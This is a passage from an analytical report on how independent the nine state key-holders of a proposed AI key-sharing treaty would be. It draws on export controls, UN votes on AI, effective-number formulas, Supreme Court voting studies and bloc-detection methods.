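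In 2026 the dispute moved to the US Congress with the House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill to bring allies' export controls into line with American ones. It would ban exports to China of all immersion DUV machines, the more advanced DUV type, and further restrict servicing there (Van Gerven, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, 2026). The Dutch government opposed the bill in May (IO+, *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules*, 2026), and its trade minister took the objections to Washington in June. The Netherlands nevertheless joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply (Tom's Hardware, *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the bill's premise, that Washington can align its allies' export controls, politically ambitious and unclear in practice.

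The American, Dutch and Japanese governments have agreed since 2023 on denying China the most advanced chipmaking machines. They have disagreed for more than two years about servicing, and they still disagree about some DUV exports. American pressure changed Dutch policy several times, but only partly and after a delay. Japan's controls came nine months after America's, and a state that took that long to contribute its key share would in effect be refusing.

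In both the chip controls and the sanctions on Russia, American allies joined the US in refusing something to another country. These cases therefore help estimate how often the US and its partners would block a request from a state outside their group, such as China, if the key-sharing scheme included it. They are much weaker evidence about whether those partners would refuse the US itself. The Hormuz refusals are a closer parallel for that question.

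### Whether EU members count as one key-holder or several

The 27 EU members in the table decided on sanctions jointly. EU sanctions require unanimity among the member governments, although a government can abstain without blocking them. According to Syropoulos and colleagues, each member then carries out the measures, and the European Commission checks that it does so properly. If the EU counts as one decision-maker, 18 of 115 yes-voters imposed sanctions, or 16% instead of 31%. Six neighbours on the list, including Norway and Albania, have a record of adopting EU measures. If they are counted with the EU, the 44 states on the list represent about a dozen separate decisions.

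TIES treats the EU as a single unit, while the country-pair version of the Global Sanctions Data Base lets researchers study each member separately. In the country-pair data, the correlation between Germany and the Netherlands will be close to 1 for EU sanctions, because both governments were carrying out the same decision.

Unanimity gives each member a veto until the decision is made. According to Wei, Germany rejected an embargo on Russian oil in April 2022 but dropped its opposition a month later, and the early sanctions spared Belgium's diamond imports, France's uranium imports and Italy's luxury exports. Slovakia held up the EU's eighteenth package of sanctions on Russia for several weeks in June and July 2025 because it feared losing Russian gas, but gave way after the Commission offered assurances. EU governments have also split in UN votes on Ukraine. Hungary voted no in February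 2025, and Slovakia abstained that December.

The EU needs the consent of all its members to impose sanctions, so one objector can prevent a joint refusal. If the EU held one share of a key under the same rule, one objector would be enough to make it refuse a request. Suppose each of the 27 governments approved 95% of requests. If they decided independently, all 27 would approve about 25% of the time (0.95²⁷). If they always agreed, the figure would be 95%. The sanctions record suggests something nearer the higher figure, since the members have repeatedly agreed on sanctions against Russia. But they often did so by granting exemptions, which would be harder to offer on a request to decrypt.

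Forethought's design gives separate shares to Germany and the Netherlands and none to the EU. A joint EU position could commit both to the same answer, but either could veto that position and decide for itself. National governments also keep some freedom where the EU has acted. Yalcin and colleagues note that Poland banned Russian coal completely, going further than the EU, while Spain, Portugal and Austria adopted only the common measures. The Dutch government negotiated with Washington over chip-making machines and issued the licences itself.

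The chip controls are the better guide to how a government would treat a share of an AI key, so an analyst should by default count Germany and the Netherlands as two key-holders whose decisions are highly correlated. The analyst should then repeat the calculation assuming the two always decide the same way, in case a future treaty or EU law makes the use of a key a joint decision.

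## How states have voted on AI, and how stable the alignments are

Export controls cover the hardware behind AI. UN votes on AI itself are fewer and more recent, and nearly all the contested ones date from autumn 2025 or later. Since then, Forethought's nine founders have aligned in several different ways.

### From consensus to recorded votes

The Assembly's first decisions on AI show little about which states side with each other, because no state asked for a vote. In March 2024, it adopted an American-led resolution with more than 120 co-sponsors, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The resolution urged states to stop using AI systems that "pose undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights". In July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity, also without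 a vote.

In August 2025, again without a vote, the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern AI. The EU welcomed the consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. At the same meeting the US asked for a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only no vote (114 to 1, with 19 abstentions). The US was willing to oppose a text alone that day, so its choice not to force a vote on the AI text suggests that it did not yet object strongly.

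In February 2026, when the Assembly voted on appointing the panel's members, the US asked for a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the US. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to one expert whom Russia had nominated, not to the panel itself.

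Since no other state voted no or abstained, each of America's eight partners either voted yes or missed the vote. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* reports that American allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere voted yes, as did Russia and China. Britain spoke in support of the panel, and the EU welcomed it on behalf of its members and of Australia, Canada and South Korea. The evidence of a yes vote is weakest for Japan and New Zealand.

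In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. This time many other states joined the US in opposing it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes objections from the US, Britain, the EU and Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, then says that Japan and three other states "also" voted against. That wording implies that at least eight of the nine founders voted no. The article doesn't mention South Korea.

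EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), reports 42. The higher number is more likely because it means 183 states voted, and 183 and 184 states voted on two other texts the committee approved along with the draft. The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December.

The founders that opposed the draft gave different reasons. The US complained that it favoured particular technologies, and Britain said it lacked consensus. The EU said it tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had begun, and Canada said the problem was mainly procedural. The draft also dealt with support for the panel and the dialogue, which most of these governments had welcomed nine months earlier. Those governments were probably resisting Russia's attempt to steer the two bodies,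 while the US objected to the bodies themselves, but a roll call shows both positions as no votes.

### Votes on AI in weapons

The First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on military AI since 2024. The US supported the first resolution but opposed a similar one in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation warned of a regime designed to impose "centralized control over a critical technology". The US also voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against one in 2025.

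The 2025 text on military AI passed by 163 votes to 5, with all eight partners in favour, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The committee also voted separately on seven of the text's operative paragraphs. The partners voted for all seven. The US voted for one and against six, and on two of those six it was the only state to vote no.

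A Mexican resolution on the risks of using AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons split the group differently. It passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Australia and New Zealand voted yes, Britain joined the US in voting no, and the other five abstained.

| State | Military AI, 2025 | AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Expert panel, February 2026 | Russian draft, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
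| United States | no | no | no | no |
| United Kingdom | yes | no | yes or absent | no |
| Canada | yes | abstained | yes or absent | no |
| Australia | yes | yes | yes or absent | no |
| New Zealand | yes | yes | yes or absent | no |
| Netherlands | yes | abstained | yes or absent | no |
| Germany | yes | abstained | yes or absent | no |
| Japan | yes | abstained | yes or absent | no |
| South Korea | yes | abstained | yes or absent | not reported |

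Votes on individual paragraphs divided the five abstainers further. Canada and Japan switched to yes on one paragraph of the nuclear text, and South Korea switched to no on another. Germany and the Netherlands abstained every time.

No nuclear-armed state voted for the Mexican text. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the US opposed it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Several of these governments are enemies, so having nuclear weapons predicted their votes better than their alliances did. An AI key could divide governments in the same way, with those that host the data centres or the leading developers resisting limits that their allies favour.

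### Why one average misleads

A key threshold requires counting abstentions as refusals, so the US refused in all four votes in the table. Its correlation with every partner is therefore undefined, but the agreement score can still be calculated. If Britain took part in the February vote, it matched the US on two of the four votes, for a score of 0.5. Britain joined the US against Mexico's and Russia's proposals and opposed it on the other two, a clear pattern that the average doesn't show.

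If these four votes had been requests to decrypt under Forethought's 6-of-9 rule, the vote on military AI would have produced eight shares, enough to decrypt over American objections. The February vote would also have allowed decryption over those objections, unless three or more partners were absent. The nuclear text would have produced two shares and the Russian draft at most one.

To see how pooling different kinds of request affects the correlation, suppose that the US and one partner consider 50 requests from a rival outside the group and 50 from members who want to use the model themselves.

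| Source of request | Number | US approves | Partner approves | Both approve | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside rival | 50 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Members | 50 | 40 | 25 | 18 | −0.20 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 35 | 26 | 0.36 |

The pooled figure of 0.36 is wrong for both kinds of request. It suggests that the partner mildly follows the US on members' requests, but the partner is slightly more likely to refuse those requests when the US approves them. More than half of the pooled covariance (0.045 of 0.085) arises only because both states approve members' requests more often than a rival's.

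An analyst should therefore estimate a separate correlation for each kind of request that the treaty allows, even though each estimate then rests on fewer votes. There are too few AI votes to do this with them alone, but they can help an analyst choose which older votes to use for each kind of request. The Russian draft resembles a rival's request, so other Russian-sponsored texts would be a reasonable source of votes for that category.

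### Which vote is closest to a decision about a key

The February vote to appoint the panel is arguably the closest to a key-holding decision. The Assembly had already created the panel, so members were deciding whether to take a specific step under an existing arrangement, much as key-holders would. The decision also took effect immediately, with the experts beginning their terms that month, whereas most other AI texts only urge or recommend action.

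Even so, the vote resembles a key-holding decision only loosely. Approving 40 experts gave no government control of a powerful system and had almost no downside for the supporters. The American objection was also bound to fail, so the US had little reason to use its leverage. Only 121 of the 193 members voted, and the absences did not affect the result, whereas a key-holder's failure to respond would count as a refusal.

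The most important difference is that in February the US wanted a no vote, whereas to stop the US from using the model alone, its partners must refuse something it wants. The partners went ahead without the US in February, which is some evidence that they could form a coalition to use a key against American wishes. But none of the AI votes tests whether they would refuse a US request. The only AI resolution that the US led, in March 2024, passed by consensus. A better test came a year later, in the voting on Ukraine.

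### The American shift since 2025

In March 2022 all nine founders voted to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 24 February 2025, the invasion's third anniversary, Ukraine and European governments proposed a resolution that again called on Russia to withdraw. It passed by 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions. The US and Russia voted no, and the other eight founders voted yes.

The US proposed its own shorter text, which called for an end to the war without blaming Russia. European governments won amendments that named Russia as the invader, and the US then abstained on its own draft. In this case, American allies refused to give the US what it asked for on a matter it cared about.

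However, the US took the original text to the Security Council the same day, where it passed with ten votes. South Korea voted yes. Britain could have vetoed the text but abstained, withholding its support without blocking the US. A split key offers no such middle option, so the abstention doesn't show which way Britain would go if it had to choose.

The American shift extends well beyond Ukraine. United Nations records show that in the First Committee in 2025, the US cast the only votes against the annual report of the Disarmament Commission (168 to 1) and a text on a security committee for Central Africa (164 to 1). They also show that in the Second Committee that autumn, only the US and Argentina opposed a resolution on digital technology for development (174 to 2). A year later, at about the time it joined 56 other states in opposing the Russian AI draft, the US was one of three opponents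 of a text on sand and dust storms. EconoTimes reports that the US objected because the text referred to meetings in Tehran.

Some of this isolation comes from a change in what reaches a vote. The Second Committee voted on 21 of the 25 texts it approved in two batches in late November 2026, according to the counts in EconoTimes and in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). That is well above the usual share in the full Assembly. In the case of the expert panel, a roll-call dataset will contain the American no vote of February 2026 but not the consensus of August 2025, in which the US took part. Part of the measured break therefore comes from disagreements that earlier American governments kept off the record or did not have. A proper comparison of 2024 with 2026 has to include the consensus decisions too.

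The shift is still real, because the US moved from yes to no on similar military AI texts within a year, and Voeten's comparison of recurring resolutions, described earlier, also found that the US had moved away from its allies in 2025. The shift changed all eight US pairs at once. The 28 pairs among its partners show no comparable break, at least on AI. In February 2026 one statement covered five of the eight partners, and in November Canada spoke for three. Governments that share a speaker have usually agreed on a position beforehand, so the partners' decisions may be more closely linked than their separate votes suggest.

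### How long an alignment lasts

The US reversed its position on military AI within ten months of a change of president. Argentina also shifted quickly. Under earlier governments it usually voted with the rest of Latin America, but in 2025, less than two years after Javier Milei became president, it joined the US and Israel in casting the only votes against a text on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East.

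Positions can also drift without a new party in power. Japan appeared to move towards the US on the Federal Reserve scale between 2021 and 2023, while the same party governed. Alignments within the EU have been steadier, but Hungary's and Slovakia's votes on Ukraine in 2025 showed that they are not fixed. Smoothed ideal points can lag behind such changes.

A key arrangement would have to survive multiple elections. Forethought's draft treaty is interim and would be replaced within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI arrived in 2028, the treaty could last until 2033, through two American presidential elections. If AGI arrived after 2040, the treaty would last until 2045, through five.

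Suppose, as a guess, that each election has a 25% chance of producing a break as large as the one in 2025. The chance of at least one would then be 44% over two elections and 76% over five. At 10% per election, the chances would be 19% and 41%. These figures leave out elections in the other eight countries, which could move a partner towards the US as easily as away from it.

The latest votes may also be a poor guide to how a United States that had signed the treaty would vote. An American government that objects to "centralized control" of AI in a non-binding text is unlikely to sign a treaty that gives eight other states shares of a key. A government that did sign would probably have different views and might vote much more like its partners. The record since 2025 is better evidence of how a successor might behave after inheriting the arrangement. The key is designed for that situation,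 so the analysis should not drop the recent votes as an anomaly.

An analyst needs votes that are recent but also numerous enough to measure a correlation. A decade of votes ending in 2026 would blend the positions of at least three American administrations into one that none of them held. For pairs that include the US, an analyst would do better to calculate a separate correlation for each administration, using the full voting record to get enough votes, and to carry the highest and lowest through the later calculations. Pairs of partners have changed less, so an analyst can pool more years for them while checking for individual breaks like Hungary's.

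## The effective number of independent key-holders

Nine key-holders form 36 pairs, so the methods described so far produce 36 correlations. An effective number condenses these into one figure that negotiators can compare with the actual count of nine. Several formulas do this, and their results can differ by a factor of almost three for the same nine states.

### The variance formula

The most common formula starts from how much the share of states approving varies from one request to the next. Score an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and suppose that every state approves a share p of requests. The variance of one state's decisions is p(1 − p). If n states decide independently, the variance of the share that approves is

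p(1 − p) / n

because the states' individual swings partly cancel out. Correlated decisions cancel out less. Each pair adds a covariance equal to its correlation times p(1 − p). With ρ for the mean correlation over all pairs, the variance becomes

[p(1 − p) / n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The effective number is the number of independent states that would produce the same variance:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

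For nine states with every pair correlated at 0.3, the effective number of independent key-holders is 9/3.4, or about 2.6. If each state approves half of all requests, the number of approvals has a standard deviation of 1.5 when the states decide independently and 2.8 when they are correlated. Correlation therefore makes near-unanimous approval and refusal more common.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) derives the same formula for teams of AI agents that answer questions together. The paper takes it from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 to correct for samples whose members resemble each other, such as people from the same neighbourhood.

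Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n shows that it has a ceiling:

effective number = 1 / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the effective number approaches 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.3, it can't exceed about 3.3. If every pair were still correlated at 0.3, sharing the key among all 193 UN members instead of nine would raise the effective number from 2.65 to 3.29.

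Which states join therefore matters more than how many join. A tenth member correlated at 0.3 with the other nine raises the effective number from 2.65 to 2.70, while a tenth member uncorrelated with them raises it to 3.16. Bertalanič and Fortuna found a similar pattern in teams of AI agents answering hard multiple-choice questions. They estimated a ceiling of about 1.2 effective agents for teams built from one model and about 1.9 for teams that mixed three model families.

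The formula assumes that all states approve at the same rate. If they do not, an analyst can calculate the corresponding effective number by multiplying n by the sum of the states' variances and dividing the result by the sum of every entry in the covariance table.

### Formulas that use the whole correlation matrix

The variance formula uses only the mean correlation. Two other formulas use the eigenvalues of the whole correlation matrix, a table with a row and a column for each state.

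If each state's decisions are rescaled to have a variance of 1, the nine states have a total variance of 9. The largest eigenvalue is the variance of the weighted sum of their decisions that varies most across requests, among sums whose squared weights add up to 1. Each of the other eight is the variance of the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. The eigenvalues always add up to 9. If the states decide independently, all nine eigenvalues are 1, and if they always decide alike, one is 9 and the other eight are 0.

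States A and B in the first section, whose correlation was 0.6, have eigenvalues of 1.6, which measures how much they move together, and 0.4, which measures how much they move apart. For nine states correlated at 0.3, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4 and belongs to the pattern in which all nine move together. The other eight eigenvalues are 0.7 each and belong to patterns in which some states move one way and some the other.

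The participation ratio, a measure borrowed from physics, is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

(3.4 + 8 × 0.7)² / (3.4² + 8 × 0.7²) = 81 / 15.48 ≈ 5.2

The sum of the squared eigenvalues always equals the sum of the squared correlations in the matrix, so the participation ratio can also be written as

n / [1 + (n − 1) × mean squared correlation]

This is the variance formula with each correlation squared. Squaring turns 0.3 into 0.09, which is why the result is so much higher. It also removes the sign, so two states that always disagree count as one decision-maker, just like two that always agree. That is reasonable if the aim is to count separate sources of decisions, because either state's decision can be inferred from the other's.

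The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalue shares. Entropy measures how evenly a total is divided. Let s be each eigenvalue's share of the total, here 3.4/9 for the largest and 0.7/9 for each of the rest. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ s·ln s) = exp(1.957) ≈ 7.1

The effective rank gives small eigenvalues more weight than the participation ratio does, because the participation ratio squares them, which makes them almost disappear. When states are equally correlated, the effective rank also grows without limit as more states are added. For 100 states with a pairwise correlation of 0.3, it is about 45, compared with 10 for the participation ratio and 3.3 for the variance formula.

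### What each formula measures

| Nine states | Variance formula | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Every pair correlated at 0.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Three blocs of three, with 0.9 inside a bloc and 0.1 between blocs | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Blocs of five and four that always oppose each other | 81 | 1 | 1 |

The variance formula measures how widely the number of approvals varies. It gives the same value in the second and third rows because the mean correlation is 0.3 in both. The participation ratio and the effective rank measure how many distinct patterns of disagreement there are, and they drop sharply when the states form blocs.

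The effective number in the last row is 81, which looks absurd but follows from the definition. The bloc of five and the bloc of four always make opposite decisions, so there are always either four or five approvals. The share approving therefore varies as little as it would among 81 independent states. In reality the group makes a single decision, and under Forethought's 6-of-9 rule it could never decrypt anything.

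The variance formula gives an effective number greater than n whenever the mean correlation is negative. For nine states the lowest possible mean is −1/8. At that value the number of approvals never changes, and the effective number is infinite. A group that included both American and Chinese allies might well have a negative mean. An analyst who gets a result above nine should look for opposed blocs and report them, because the figure does not mean the key has extra safeguards.

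All three formulas can overstate independence when some states are more willing to approve than others. Suppose one government approves half of all requests and another approves 90%, including every request the first approves. The correlation between their decisions is only 0.33, even though the first never approves a request that the second refuses.

The variance formula is the best default for a key threshold, since the threshold depends on the number of approvals. The participation ratio is worth reporting alongside it as a check for blocs. Neither figure means much without its formula, because different formulas, correctly applied, can give very different results. For nine states correlated at 0.3, a critic of a treaty could calculate that it provided fewer than three independent checks, while a supporter could get seven from another formula.

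Bertalanič and Fortuna report a large gap of this kind in real data. When thirty copies of one AI model revised their own answers to maths problems, the entropy of their answers gave an effective number of 6.1. But the correlation in whether the copies were right or wrong was about 0.7 to 0.9, which gives an effective number of 1.1 to 1.4 with the variance formula. The copies gave different wrong answers, which raised the entropy, but they tended to go wrong on the same problems.

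### The Supreme Court as a precedent

The closest precedent is Lawrence Sirovich's *A Pattern Analysis of the Second Rehnquist US Supreme Court* (2003), which estimated how many independent justices the nine-member court amounted to. The same nine had sat together since 1994, and The Washington Post's *Supreme Court Independence, by the Numbers* reports that the study analysed 468 opinions.

Edelman, in *The Dimension of the Supreme Court*, explains the method. Sirovich recorded each case as a string of nine entries, with 1 for a justice in the majority and −1 for one in the minority, and worked out what share of cases had each pattern. The entropy of those shares, in bits, is

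I = −Σ p·log₂ p

Nine justices who voted by tossing coins would produce 256 equally likely patterns, counting each of the 512 ways to vote and its mirror image as one pattern because they have the same majority and minority. The entropy of these patterns is 8 bits, one less than the number of justices, so Sirovich added one to the entropy to get the number of independent justices. The real court had an entropy of 3.68 bits, equivalent to 4.68 independent justices.

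The result depends heavily on which cases are included. According to The Washington Post, 47% of the decisions were unanimous, and leaving them out raised the figure to 6.2. The UN's consensus resolutions present the same problem. Sirovich also dropped 30% of cases because the votes were incomplete or ambiguous, including those in which a justice voted differently on different parts. Edelman objects that such split votes are part of the variation the method is supposed to measure.

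Edelman also argues that justices who reach the same result for different reasons should not count as agreeing. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), five justices struck down all sodomy laws, while Sandra Day O'Connor would have struck down only those aimed at gay people. Sirovich's method counts O'Connor as agreeing with the majority. Grouping justices only when they signed the same opinion gives 6.87. Edelman thinks this probably overstates the differences and would average the two figures, which gives about 5.8. Sirovich's approach is better for a key, because a share works the same whatever a government's reasons for contributing it.

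Edelman also criticizes entropy for depending only on how often each voting pattern occurs and not on who is in it, which matters more for key-holders. A court that is always unanimous and a court that always splits 5–4 along the same lines both have an entropy of 0, so both count as one justice. Under a 6-of-9 threshold, nine states that always approved together would decrypt every time, while a fixed majority of five would always be one approval short. High entropy doesn't guarantee good decisions either, since nine governments that decided by tossing coins would get the highest possible score.

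Sirovich also used a method closely related to eigenvalues to describe the court in fewer dimensions. His abstract, reproduced in *Linear Algebra and the Supreme Court*, reports that two dimensions are enough to describe the margins of all decisions. The political scientist Keith Poole responded in Voteview's *The Unidimensional Supreme Court* (2003), objecting, in Edelman's summary, that the court has only one dimension once the unanimous cases are excluded. Edelman adds that the two-dimensional version gets the margins roughly right but can put individual justices on the wrong side. For *Lawrence v. Texas*, it places Anthony Kennedy, who wrote for the majority, closer to the minority. Its errors are worst when swing justices leave their usual side, which matters for key-holding because swing states would decide whether a key reaches its threshold.

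A later study, *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*, tests independence without calculating an effective number. It compares real courts with hypothetical ones whose justices' votes are uncorrelated, and finds that individual votes are easier to predict in the real courts. The same test would work for key-holders. If an analyst can predict one government's vote from the others' votes better than from its own approval rate, that government is not deciding independently.

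### Voting-bloc entropy

Blockchain organisations have a similar problem with hidden coordination. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members vote on how to run a project or spend its funds, usually with one vote per token they own. Ownership can look widely spread even when many owners act together. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) introduced voting-bloc entropy, which measures how evenly tokens are spread across blocs of voters with aligned interests.

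In *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a clustering method to sort voters into blocs, then an entropy formula to measure how evenly the blocs share the tokens. Nobody can observe voters' interests directly, so the practical version groups voters by their voting history. Replacing tokens with key shares adapts the measure to a treaty, including one that gives some states several shares.

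One test of the measure used Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange whose token-holders vote on proposals in two rounds. The first round is meant to build agreement, so the second should show larger blocs. Average entropy fell from 1.31 bits in the first round to 1.15 in the second, equivalent to a drop from about 2.5 equally sized blocs to 2.2. Measures based only on token ownership would have shown no change. The measure moved in the expected direction, but the test can't show whether 2.5 is the right number.

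The result depends on how an analyst draws the blocs and which entropy measure they use. Suppose they sort Forethought's nine founders by defence treaty and place the US in NATO. The five founders in NATO then form one bloc, Australia and New Zealand form another, and Japan and South Korea are each a bloc of their own. The entropy of this grouping is equivalent to 3.2 equal blocs. Putting the US and all its allies in one bloc gives 1, and treating every state as separate gives 9. Min-entropy, which considers only the largest bloc's share, gives 1.8 for the treaty-based blocs instead of 3.2.

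The clustering settings can also cap the score. In a survey of 34 DAOs, Fábrega and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at three, to match votes of yes, no and abstain. With that setting, nine fully independent key-holders would score at most 3. Clustering also puts each pair of states in either the same cluster or different ones, which suits states that nearly always vote together but not nine states correlated at 0.3.

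Fábrega and colleagues' treatment of inactive voters fits key-holders poorly. They put apathetic voters in a single bloc because having little at stake gives those voters similar interests. A government that doesn't answer a decryption request may care a great deal about it but be unable to decide in time. An analyst should count its silence as a refusal without assuming that the government shares interests with other silent key-holders.

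### Whether the effective number predicts majority decisions

Treating nine states with an effective number of 2.6 as two or three independent states may give a poor estimate of how often they would reach a majority. Bertalanič and Fortuna use a similar method to predict the accuracy of teams of models. They assume that the number of correct votes in a team follows a bell curve, and use the effective number to set its width. Their predictions were off by an average of no more than 1.4 percentage points for teams made up of copies of one model, but the error reached 7.2 points for mixed teams. They attribute the larger error partly to question difficulty varying from model to model.

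In *The Phases of Hierarchy*, McCaul (2026) derives the same effective number and the same ceiling of 1/ρ, but argues that neither determines how a majority behaves, which depends on how the count of votes crosses the threshold. McCaul uses a copying model, in which all voters follow one common decision with some fixed probability and otherwise vote independently. The probability of copying equals the correlation between any two voters, so the effective number has a ceiling. But whenever the voters do not copy, a large majority is as decisive as it would be with no correlation.

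An example shows why both can be right. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time and every pair is correlated at 0.3. The correlation could come from copying or from more gradual influence. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) models gradual influence with voters who keep adopting the opinions of people they meet, including a few leaders who never change their minds. The last row below uses the version of the model in which voters always conform.

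| Chance that the majority is right | Nine voters | Very large group |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve based on the effective number | 63% | 65% |
| Copying model | 69% | 88% |
| Gradual influence | 63% | 64% |

The effective number is identical in all three rows, at 2.6 for nine voters and 3.3 for a very large group. It fixes the variance of the count but not the shape of its distribution. Gradual influence spreads the count fairly smoothly, so the bell curve works well. Copying produces either a unanimous vote or an independent one, and a bell curve describes that mixture badly, especially in large groups. Braha and de Aguiar cite earlier work by Kaniovski that makes the general point that different patterns of dependence can have the same pairwise correlations but very different majority accuracy.

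The choice of model depends on why governments agree. Shared interests that affect some requests more than others resemble gradual influence, while a crisis in which the US presses all its partners at once is closer to copying. The effective number is not enough to tell these cases apart, so an analyst needs a model of the whole distribution of approvals to estimate how often a 6-of-9 threshold would be met.

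### Errors from too few votes

Each of the 36 correlations has its own sampling error, and the formulas respond to it differently. The participation ratio has a systematic bias, because squaring makes negative errors look like correlation just as positive ones do. In a sample of T votes, independent states have an average squared correlation of about 1/(T − 1) by chance. Over 12 votes, roughly a year of the State Department's important votes, nine fully independent states would have a participation ratio of about

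9 / (1 + 8/11) ≈ 5.2

which is the same as for nine states whose true correlations are all 0.3. Over 120 votes the figure would be 8.4. Subtracting 1/(T − 1) from the mean squared correlation removes most of this bias when correlations are low. The effective rank is also too low in small samples.

A small sample of votes also limits how high these measures can go. With T votes, at most T − 1 eigenvalues can be above zero, so neither the participation ratio nor the effective rank can exceed T − 1. For the four AI votes in the previous section, the limit is therefore three, however independent the governments were. Sirovich's method needs even more data because it estimates how often each complete voting pattern occurs. A sample of 100 cases has at most 100 different patterns and an entropy of at most 6.6 bits, so even nine justices voting independently and at random could not score above 7.6.

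The variance formula is less affected because errors in different pairs partly cancel out in the mean, though they cancel less when the states really are correlated. If the true correlation is 0.3, the mean from 12 votes has a standard error of about 0.12. Means within one standard error of the true value then give an effective number between 2.1 and 3.7. With 120 votes, the range narrows to between 2.4 and 2.9. For nine independent states and 12 votes, the corresponding range is 6.4 to 15, so a figure above nine can also arise by chance.

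These ranges are too narrow for UN data because many resolutions come back every year, and the repeated votes are not really separate. Resampling the votes at random many times and recalculating the effective number each time gives a safer range. Bertalanič and Fortuna resample at least 300 times for their confidence intervals, drawing whole questions so that all the agents' answers to a question stay together. For UN votes, an analyst should draw whole groups of recurring resolutions, keeping every state's vote on each one.

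Absences can also make the effective rank undefined. If an analyst calculates each pair's correlation from the votes both states attended, the 36 correlations come from different sets of votes and may be inconsistent with one another. Some eigenvalues can then be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Raising some correlations by hand to reflect alliance treaties can have the same effect. Counting absences as refusals, as a key threshold would, avoids the problem with absences because the analyst can use the same votes for every pair. After any adjustment for treaties, the analyst should check that no eigenvalue is negative before calculating an effective number.

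## How blocs shrink blocking and colluding coalitions

The effective number doesn't show which states would act together or how often they would reach the threshold, and a treaty designer needs to know both. Sorting the key-holders into blocs helps with the first, and modeling their joint decisions helps with the second.

### Finding blocs in UN votes

Researchers look for blocs with community detection, a family of methods that divide a network into groups with unusually strong ties inside them. Macon, Mucha and Porter (2010), in *Community Structure in the United Nations General Assembly*, did this for every session from 1946 to 2008 except one that held a single vote. They dropped unanimous votes and counted, for each pair of states, how often both voted yes, both voted no or both abstained. A computer then searched for the division with the highest modularity, which in its simplest form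 is the sum, over all pairs of states in the same bloc, of

A_ij − γ·k_i·k_j / T

A_ij is the number of times states i and j agreed, k_i is the total of state i's agreements with all other states, and T is the sum of those totals. The term k_i·k_j/T is roughly the number of agreements the pair would have if every state spread its agreements among the others in proportion to their totals. Putting two states in the same bloc raises the score if they agreed more than this and lowers it if they agreed less. The resolution, γ, sets how much agreement a pair needs to raise the score. Its standard value is 1, and higher values produce smaller blocs.

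An invented example shows how much depends on γ. Nine states vote 100 times. Five of them form one close group, and the other four form two close pairs. States in the same group agree on 90 votes and states in different groups on 70. A member of the five then has 640 agreements in total, a member of a pair has 580, and T is 5,520. The expected number of agreements between a member of the five and a member of a pair is 640 × 580 / 5,520, or about 67. They actually agree on 70, so at γ = 1 the method puts them in the same bloc. Higher values of γ break the group up in stages:

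| Resolution (γ) | Blocs | Blocs needed to block, 6-of-9 rule | Blocs needed to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.04 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.04 to 1.15 | 5 and 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.15 to 1.21 | 5, 2 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.21 to 1.48 | 2, 2 and five single states | 2 | 4 |
| Above 1.48 | Nine single states | 4 | 6 |

The votes are the same in every row, but an analyst who reports only the default setting would conclude that the nine states make a single decision, while one who sets γ at 1.5 would count them as nine separate checks.

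The usual remedy is to try many values of γ and look for a plateau, a range over which the division stays the same. Onnela, Fenn and colleagues (2010), in *Taxonomies of networks from community structure*, explain that blocs on a plateau tend to be robust, because they hold together as the pressure on them to split increases. But they also show that a plateau can mean very little if many ties have the same strength. Those ties all become too weak at the same value of γ, so a division can appear to survive a large change in the network when γ has hardly moved.

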